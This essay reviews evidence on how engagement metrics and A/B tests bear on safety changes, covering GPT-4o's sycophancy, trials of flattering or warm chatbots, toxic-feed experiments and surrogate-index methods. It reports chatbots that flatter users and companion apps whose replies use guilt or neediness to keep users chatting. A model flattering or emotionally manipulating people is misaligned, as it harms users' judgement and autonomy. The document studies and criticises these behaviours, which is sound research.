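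The 5% figure was the increase in daily users that OpenAI hoped to achieve, so it isn't evidence that safety changes had reduced use by that amount. Under pressure from competitors, the company might have set the same goal even if its model had never changed. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than how often it validated people, so a drop in use after the switch could have had many causes.

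Making GPT-5 less validating could have reduced ChatGPT use even if total use rose. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and about 800 million by the time of the investigation. Suppose the number of daily users grew by 7% over some period but would have grown by 10% without the change. ChatGPT would then have had 2.7% fewer daily users than it would otherwise have had. To estimate the real effect, OpenAI would need to randomly assign users to two versions of GPT-5 that differed only in how much they validated people.

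The memo is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed. They thought the safer model was putting users off, and such a belief can affect a product whether or not anyone has measured the effect. The company was already changing the product. By mid-October, Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers could choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

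### Choosing versions by return visits

A company can end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone wanting one. Suppose a team tests four new versions that each differ slightly from the current one in the quality of their answers and, by accident, in how much they flatter people. Both differences affect how many users return the next day. In this invented example, the team's test measures only the last column.

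| Version | Effect of better answers | Effect of flattery | Measured change in return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4% | 0 | +0.4% |
| B | +0.1% | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| C | +0.3% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| D | +0.2% | −0.2% | 0 |

A team that launches the version with the most return visits will choose B, whose answers improved the least. If flattery and answer quality vary independently and affect return visits equally, the winner among five versions will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the typical candidate in both flattery and quality. The method therefore does improve the product, but if each round starts from the previous winner, the extra flattery accumulates too. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

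The same reasoning applies to anything else that brings people back, including emotional dependence. Picking one version of a model from a handful shifts its behaviour only slightly, though, while a reward signal influences every step of training. The thumbs-up reward and the A/B test probably both favoured flattery in HH.

In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The Bing experiment provides good support for this, since people given worse search results used the service on fewer days. A company that ignored return visits would lose a valuable warning that its answers had got worse.

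Return visits alone don't show which of the two explanations is right, but knowing what people came back for would help. If a new version brings more people back for help with spreadsheets, better answers are the more likely reason. If the increase comes mostly from conversations about users' relationships, the company should check for flattery and dependence.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would solve the problem only if people grow tired of flattery.

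### Whether people tire of warmth and flattery

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ in how warm or agreeable they are. Making a chatbot less flattering is a plausible safety intervention, so comparing the participants' outcomes gives a rough idea of its possible benefits and drawbacks, although none of these trials tested a safety change at a company.

People tend to favour the flattering chatbot after a short conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were especially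 likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to choose it than the other chatbots as the one that gave the most useful advice.

The most detailed evidence on how this appeal changes comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. The trial used five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, made by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity that made it behave more like a friend. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed personal experiences, while the coldest were formal and distant. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

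In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to four points because participants found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. A test that ended after the first session would therefore have overstated the difference a month later nearly threefold. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

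The difference shrank but did not reverse. At the same pace it would have closed after another 11 or 12 sessions, but the trial gives no reason to assume the pace would continue. The trial also compared all the warm versions with all the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was only mildly warm, and moderate warmth was the most appealing. A company that made such a model slightly more formal would probably lose less than the full difference.

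Flattery may not lose its appeal in the same way. In a second experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. All three chatbots ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers made the neutral one by using a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply, and a company could do something similar in practice. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with the affirming chatbot felt better understood from the start, and the difference between them and the neutral group grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot retained nothing from earlier conversations.

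In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood every week, especially by the warmer versions. The two trials differed in country, model and the behaviour they varied, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. Together they give no strong reason to expect users who enjoy flattery in the first week to dislike it by the fourth.

Neither trial could measure retention, because the researchers set the schedule of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also paid a bonus to people who completed it, so someone bored with a formal chatbot still had a reason to come back. About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed the schedule, with no significant difference between the three versions. The change in engagement ratings is therefore only indirect evidence about how many daily users a company would lose or gain.

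### What less flattery does for users

A single conversation with a chatbot can affect how people think about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, so it would have scored higher on a test of user satisfaction despite leaving people less willing to make amends.

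These figures probably overstate what a company would achieve by removing flattery, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

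Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattered group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. The experiment measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues' work, so both results can be right, but this one suggests that only removing praise may help people less than telling them they are wrong.

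Three weeks of flattery had small effects. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people, but their preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker. This preference was the only one of the trial's four main outcomes that differed significantly. The flattered group did not feel less understood by other people, become less intellectually humble or rate themselves more highly compared with the average person.

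The result for satisfaction with social contact needs confirmation because it was a secondary measure. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because validation could do more harm there. The average effect across everything people ask a chatbot is likely smaller. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a small effect on each could add up to a large one.

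Kirk and colleagues found that people became more attached to warm versions. After conversations ended, users of these versions reported about six points more sadness on a 100-point scale and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between warm and cold versions in users' emotional health (such as depression and anxiety) or social health (such as loneliness).

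Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This estimate is based on each participant's trend over a few weeks, which is a noisy measure. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

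Trials of AI tutors can measure harm more directly, by taking the tutor away and testing what pupils have learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment in high-school maths, summarised in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. Pupils with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better in practice but worse afterwards without it. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. A company that looked only at practice results would have missed both the harm from the unrestricted tutor and most of the benefit of the guardrails.

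### When a chatbot won't let people leave

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, are a clear case where users can be engaged without enjoying themselves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this in 200 chats.

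De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

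| Reply to a goodbye | Extra messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

An A/B test that measured messages or time spent would count removing any of the five tactics as a loss. For the coercive and needy replies, the last column suggests that this loss could later become a gain, because fewer users would leave in annoyance. But this evidence comes from people who had not used the chatbot and were stating what they would do with an imaginary app.

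The hint about "one more thing" is more troublesome because it kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit, so neither experiment gives a company a commercial reason to remove it. The case for removing it has to rest on users' interests. People stayed out of curiosity, and in a follow-up experiment that tested only this tactic, they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got an ordinary farewell. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after one of the five tactics and found that three-quarters of users had repeated that they wanted to go. However, each participant saw the hint only once, and a user who saw it every evening might soon learn to ignore it or start to resent the app.

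### Heavy use and its effects

Trials of general chatbot use may show whether talking to a chatbot every day is good or bad for people, but not the benefits and drawbacks of a particular safety change. The best known is a four-week study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

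Even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, and daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT because of it, so heavy use did not necessarily cause the loneliness. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, which Fang and colleagues note could have been due to holidays or the season.

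The randomised parts of the study are stronger evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But voice had increased use, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who used the chatbot for five minutes a day was therefore a light user in the expressive-voice group but a fairly heavy one in the text group. Adjusting for time compares these two kinds of user, who may differ in other ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describing the same study, report simply that voice made no difference.

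Among heavy users, the neutral voice, which OpenAI had instructed to be more professional, was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. This finding also depends on how long people chose to talk, but it is a reason not to assume that a more formal chatbot will protect people.

The topic of conversation may matter as well. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters or British politics. After a month, the emotional health of the personal group was slightly worse than that of the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Personal conversations were more engaging at first, but not by the end.

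Companies could use findings like these to justify break reminders or daily limits, but a link between heavy use and loneliness is weak support for either. If people use chatbots more because they are lonely, a limit would take away a source of company without making them less lonely. To find out whether a limit helps, researchers would have to assign it to some users at random and compare how they and the other users were doing some months later.

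## What field experiments on safer feeds found and could not see

Academic researchers have run larger and longer trials on social media feeds than on chatbots, often without the platforms' help. In many of these trials, participants install a browser extension, a small program that rearranges a site's posts before they appear on screen. Everyone else on the site keeps the ordinary feed.

### Five rankings on three platforms

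Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used such an extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the US presidential election of 2024. They randomly assigned 9,386 adults to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
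- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mostly with posts that go against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics.

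The main harm they measured was *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings about supporters of their own party and supporters of the other. Participants also answered questions about their experiences on each site, such as learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world, and the extension recorded active time. In the table, the first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

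| Ranking | Polarization | Positive experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† |
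| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Pooled, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 |

Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between the parties on a 100-point warmth scale narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization.

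The polarization result is fairly fragile. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes the researchers registered in advance. If none of the ten had changed, and they were independent, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. But polarization fell under all five rankings, which would be a little surprising if none of them affected it. The fall in positive experiences is much less likely to be a fluke than the fall in polarization.

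Well-being did not measurably change. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 in either direction.

The pooled figures for time are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they almost exactly match the paper's separate figures for the two bridging rankings. A simple average of the five results for X would be +0.13 minutes, not the pooled +0.32. The rows for individual rankings are therefore a better guide.

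The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in a post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know why time spent rose on X and fell elsewhere. It suggests that the worse experiences may be due to a lack of user testing, or to news about the other party being depressing.

#### Did the safer feeds cost engagement?

On X, Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking lowered polarization while people spent about 16% longer on the site. This is good evidence that changing a platform's own ranking doesn't always reduce use. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can do more good for society without hurting their business.

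But the data don't fully support the paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites, so the pooled loss of 0.19 minutes is about 2%. The margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%. YouTube initially lost only 0.5% of watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss that a platform would take seriously. Total time also fell clearly among participants who had barely used X beforehand, which suggests that the extra time on X offset losses elsewhere.

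Averages also hide who changed their behaviour. Total time hardly changed among Democrats but fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among everyone else. A company might find that pattern harder to defend than a slightly larger loss spread evenly across users.

The experiment's six-month length is a strength because it allows for much of the slow adjustment that short tests miss. The actual treatment was somewhat shorter, since some rankings did not start on Facebook until late October and the final survey took place in mid-January. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones. Both the benefit and the loss might be larger if the change applied everywhere.

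### Hiding toxic posts

An earlier experiment found a clearer drop in use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter (now X). For six weeks, an extension hid text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from one of two groups if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

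Among people with the filter, an index of nine kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked whether people had moved to their phones and found that those with the filter also posted fewer tweets from Twitter's mobile app.

Users with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day, or 22%, on a list of 38 related sites where it did not apply, with most of the increase on other social media such as Reddit. A platform that acts alone may therefore lose users' time to competitors that still show toxic posts. If all platforms adopted the filter, each might lose less, and users would be less likely to find the same material elsewhere.

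A second experiment, with 4,120 people, helps explain the loss. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing. There was also some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again, but not posts that were merely profane. Some of the engagement a filter removes may therefore be time people would rather not have spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* similarly reports that users in a randomised experiment did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's engagement ranking selected for them.

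The loss to the platform is real, whatever users think of the time they spent. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

### Trials that found no loss

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts further down people's feeds on X instead of hiding them. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, and a browser extension demoted posts with at least four. After a week, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. A parallel experiment added such posts, and participants there felt 2.48 degrees colder. The two experiments had 1,256 participants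 in total.

Demotion had no statistically significant effect on engagement, but this is weak evidence that engagement stayed the same. People reshared 0.46% of posts with the safer feed and 0.74% without it, and they liked 4.15% with it and 4.96% without it. These differences are sizeable, but the trial was too small to distinguish them from chance. Participants had also agreed to use X every day, so the trial was a poor test of whether they would have come back on their own.

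William Brady and colleagues ran an eight-week study around the same election on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed or one that reduced the influence of extreme users, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

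Descriptions of how that feed worked differ. Northwestern University describes it as demoting very frequent posters, making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes it as showing less from the loudest accounts without judging content. The difference matters to a company that wants to copy the feed, because a rule based only on accounts needs no toxicity classifier.

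Brady told Kellogg Insight that the supposed trade-off may be overstated. But the study compared the safer feed with an engagement-based feed that the researchers had built themselves, and a large platform's feed has had years of tuning. People enjoyed the safer feed more than the researchers' version, but that doesn't show that a safer feed would match the platform's version on daily use.

Meta's experiments with academics during the 2020 US election tested broader changes. A chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, without a detectable effect on polarization. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, it also increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The drop in time spent was large, but the chronological feed was hardly a safety intervention. Another experiment showed people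 less content from sources that shared their politics, which reduced neither polarization nor time spent.

These results may be mixed because the experiments differed in what people saw in place of a harmful post. The toxicity experiment removed posts and replies, while most of the others reordered posts or replaced them. The experiments also differed in their platforms, dates and participants, so nobody can yet tell how much of the difference in results comes from removing posts rather than reordering or replacing them.

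### Why switching a feature off may show nothing

Most of these trials changed the feeds of people who had already used the ordinary feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that history matters. The study randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

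Among people already using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on attitudes. Neither switch affected polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and that people kept following them after it was switched off, which likely explains the asymmetry. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the trial, so they may also have differed in other ways.

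*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such trials to asking experienced users of a language app to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

A company deciding whether to remove a feature still needs to know the effect of removing it, which may really be close to zero for existing users. But if the feature does its harm early and the harm persists, removing it would protect people who join later, and a trial on current users would miss nearly all of that benefit.

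### When everyone gets the change

A trial that alters individual feeds compares people who have the change with people who don't, while nearly everyone they know still has the ordinary feed. Suppose a filter removes ten hostile posts a week from a user's feed and also makes the user calmer. If all the user's friends had the filter, they would be calmer too, and would write five fewer hostile posts a week for the user to see. A full launch would then reduce the user's exposure by 15 posts a week, but the trial would measure a reduction of only about ten.

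An ordinary A/B test would find a reduction of ten, which is the difference between people with the filter and people without it. If half of everyone's friends have the filter, people with it see 12.5 fewer posts and people without it see 2.5 fewer, because their friends have calmed down too. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Some companies randomise whole groups of connected users to deal with it.

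Interference can be very large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that showed people which of their friends had voted. The experiment led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through the friends of people in it. A comparison of individual users would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

It may be smaller for toxic posts. In the experiment that hid them, participants' own posts became 25% less toxic on Twitter and 30% less toxic on Facebook, even though the extension didn't alter what they wrote. The filter left 27% of the usual toxicity in people's feeds. If everyone's posts became 25% less toxic and the filter still let through the same share, about 20% would be left, a reduction of about 80% instead of 73%, before any further rounds of influence.

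Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect such problems to make most effects look smaller than they are, so they warn against reading null results as reassurance. A trial on individual users could understate the loss of activity as well as the benefit. When someone comments less, their friends have fewer reasons to open the app, and those friends are mostly outside the treatment group.

#### What creators would do

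Creators have no reason to change their posts when a few thousand scattered users get a different feed. A full launch would give them a reason. A Polish political party, for example, changed its posts when Facebook rebuilt its feed in 2018. Stray and colleagues expect creators' changes to add to the benefit of a safer feed, because politicians and journalists would gain more reach by being constructive.

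Creators could also learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. The team had planned to reward posts for nuance, but dropped that measure after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had launched it, people could have reached a larger audience just by writing more.

Some of the rankings would also work differently at full scale. Challenging Stereotypes took its replacement posts from 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit communities. A trial barely affects those sources, but if a whole platform used the ranking, they could supply up to a fifth of everyone's feed. That would give them enormous influence and make them obvious targets for manipulation.

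Outcomes for a whole society are even harder to measure, because a country cannot have the safer feed and the ordinary one at the same time, and an election has only one result. Researchers can measure whether individual voters become less hostile, but they need further assumptions to say whether politics as a whole would.

### How many people a test needs

A change can also have an effect that is simply too small or too rare for a trial to detect. A common rule for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

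*n* ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome (how much it differs between people) and δ is the effect to detect. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², and people round the 15.7 to 16.

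For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, *n* is 16/0.05², or 6,400 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number. Detecting the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found would take about 22,000 people per group with a single survey at the end. They could use fewer because they also surveyed people beforehand and measured how each person changed, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Even so, if the true effect was 0.027, their trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. The Bluesky study had about 670 people per group, enough to detect effects of roughly 0.15 standard deviations by the same rule.

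#### Rare harms

For a harm that a person either experiences or doesn't, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people affected. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A safety change that reduced this by 10% would lower it from 0.07% to 0.063%:

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00007² ≈ 2.3 million people per group

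A test of that size would have to detect the difference between about 1,600 affected people in one group and 1,440 in the other. With 6,400 people per group, those numbers would be 4.5 and 4.

With 800 million weekly users, a 10% reduction would mean about 56,000 fewer people showing these signs each week. OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, but small companion apps and universities do not.

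Detection errors increase the number of people a test needs. If half the people flagged were false positives whom the change could not affect, a 10% fall in real cases would appear as a 5% fall in flagged ones, and the test would need about 9.1 million people per group.

A company could instead study people at higher risk. Suppose that 20% of users who have shown signs of a crisis before will do so again during the test. Detecting a 10% fall in that rate would take only 6,400 people per group. But the company would have to identify these users and knowingly leave half of them without the protection, and the result might not apply to people in their first crisis.

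An average can also hide large effects on small groups. If a safer feed produced a large improvement in well-being, a full standard deviation, for 1% of users, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. The well-being result from the six-month trial is compatible with such a benefit, and equally compatible with harm of the same size to a different 1%.

### A measured loss and an unmeasured benefit

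Companies can usually measure lost activity more easily than rare harm. In an invented example, 60% of a service's 100 million weekly users open it on a given day, and 0.07% suffer serious harm each week. A safety change would lower daily use to 59.7% and reduce the harm by 10%. The company tests the change with 500,000 people in each group.

| Outcome | True effect | Chance of a significant result |
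|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 60% to 59.7% | 86% |
| Serious harm | 0.07% to 0.063% | 26% |

If the errors in the two measurements are independent, about 64% of such tests will find a significant loss of use and no significant reduction in harm. Managers who treat a nonsignificant result as zero will conclude that the change reduces use without reducing harm, and will reject it. The change would actually spare 7,000 people a week from harm and lose 300,000 daily users. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it, but these managers would reject the change without weighing the two effects.

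The bias depends on both sample size and what a company measures. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe agreed that ranking changes can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment. Effects on well-being or polarization are seldom large enough for a typical experiment to detect. A team that judges a change only by users' overall well-being will therefore probably fail to detect the benefit of even a useful change.

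A sceptic can reply that an undetected benefit may not exist, since plenty of sensible ideas fail. Add News was designed to teach people more about current events, but after months of extra news, the survey detected no gain in its users' knowledge over the control group's. If a safety team could always appeal to benefits too small to measure, no experiment would count against its work, and users and the company would have to put up with the drawbacks of changes that help nobody.

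Both mistakes come from reducing an estimate to "significant" or "not significant". In the invented test, a typical result for harm would be a 10% reduction, with a margin of error from a 25% reduction to a 5% increase. Managers could compare that whole range with the loss of users, and give more weight to the larger reductions if smaller studies of high-risk users had already shown that the change works. If the range excluded any reduction large enough to justify the loss, they would have good reason to reject the change.

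## Predicting long-run effects from short tests

A larger test narrows the margin of error, but it can't measure an effect that hasn't happened yet. If a safety change affects daily use only after six months, a company that has to decide after two weeks needs to predict that effect from what users did in those two weeks.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the best-known method. It combines two sets of data. In the short test, the company knows who received the change and how everyone behaved for two weeks, but not what they will do later. In its older records, it knows how people behaved over two weeks and what they did six months later, but those people need not have been in any experiment. The method has three steps:

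1. Use the older records to learn how to predict the long-run outcome from short-run measurements, known as *proxies*.
2. Make that prediction for every person in both groups of the short test.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the comparison group from the average for the group with the change.

The prediction is called the *surrogate index*:

μ(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* among people with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*

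*Y* is the long-run outcome, *S* is the set of proxies, and *X* is what the company knew about each person beforehand, such as age or past activity.

In an invented example, a feed company wants to predict how many days people will use its app in the sixth month. It uses older records to derive the formula 2 + 3 × (active days per week) + 0.5 × (posts saved per week). In a two-week test of a clickbait demotion, the comparison group averages 5.00 active days and 2.0 saved posts a week, so the prediction is 18.00 days. The group with less clickbait averages 4.98 active days and 2.2 saved posts, so the prediction is 18.04 days. The estimated long-run effect is a gain of 0.04 days in the sixth month, although active days fell during the test.

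Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme for welfare recipients, using nine years of data on participants. They set aside the later data from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three others. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to Riverside's measured effect, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with all nine years of data, because the index leaves out changes in employment that the proxies don't predict.

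### What has to be true

The method gives the right answer under three assumptions. In the table, *W* shows whether a person received the change, *P* shows whether the person comes from the test or the older records, and ⊥ means "is unrelated to".

| Assumption | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded assignment | *W* ⊥ (*Y*₀, *Y*₁, *S*₀, *S*₁), given *X* | No hidden factor affects both who gets the change and how they behave |
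| Surrogacy | *W* ⊥ *Y*, given *S* and *X* | Among people with the same short-run behaviour, those with and without the change do equally well later |
| Comparability | *P* ⊥ *Y*, given *S* and *X* | The same short-run behaviour leads to the same average outcome in the test as in the older records |

An A/B test meets the assignment condition by design. Surrogacy is much harder to satisfy, because the whole long-run effect has to pass through the measured proxies. If less clickbait makes people trust a feed more, but that trust doesn't yet show in their clicks or visits, the index won't reflect it.

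Athey and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on how well the proxies predict which group a person was in, and is small if they predict it almost perfectly. In most tests on large platforms, the two groups behave almost identically, so the proxies predict group membership poorly and the index misses nearly all of the effect that doesn't pass through them. The company can't detect this problem from these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the change and the long-run outcome.

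Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the proxies. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) give the example of free time on a subscription streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep subscribing. Older records therefore make watching seem better at preventing cancellations than it is. An index built from them would exaggerate both the benefit of a change that increases watching and the loss from a safety change that reduces it.

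In the worst case, the prediction has the wrong sign, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose 80 of every 100 subscribers are certain to stay and the other 20 might cancel. A change makes the first group watch ten more minutes a day and the second group five minutes less. Average watching rises by seven minutes, so the index predicts better retention, even though the only subscribers who might cancel now like the service less.

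This kind of bias is common in practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that when researchers applied a range of observational methods to Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, the estimates of long-run effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. A surrogate estimate's margin of error doesn't account for this bias, so a manager may see a narrow range that excludes the true effect.

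### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest published check comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms, each compared with a control group. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the daily values of the same outcome in the first 14. They then checked whether a company that launched every version with a statistically significant gain would have launched the same versions using the prediction as using the full 63 days of data.

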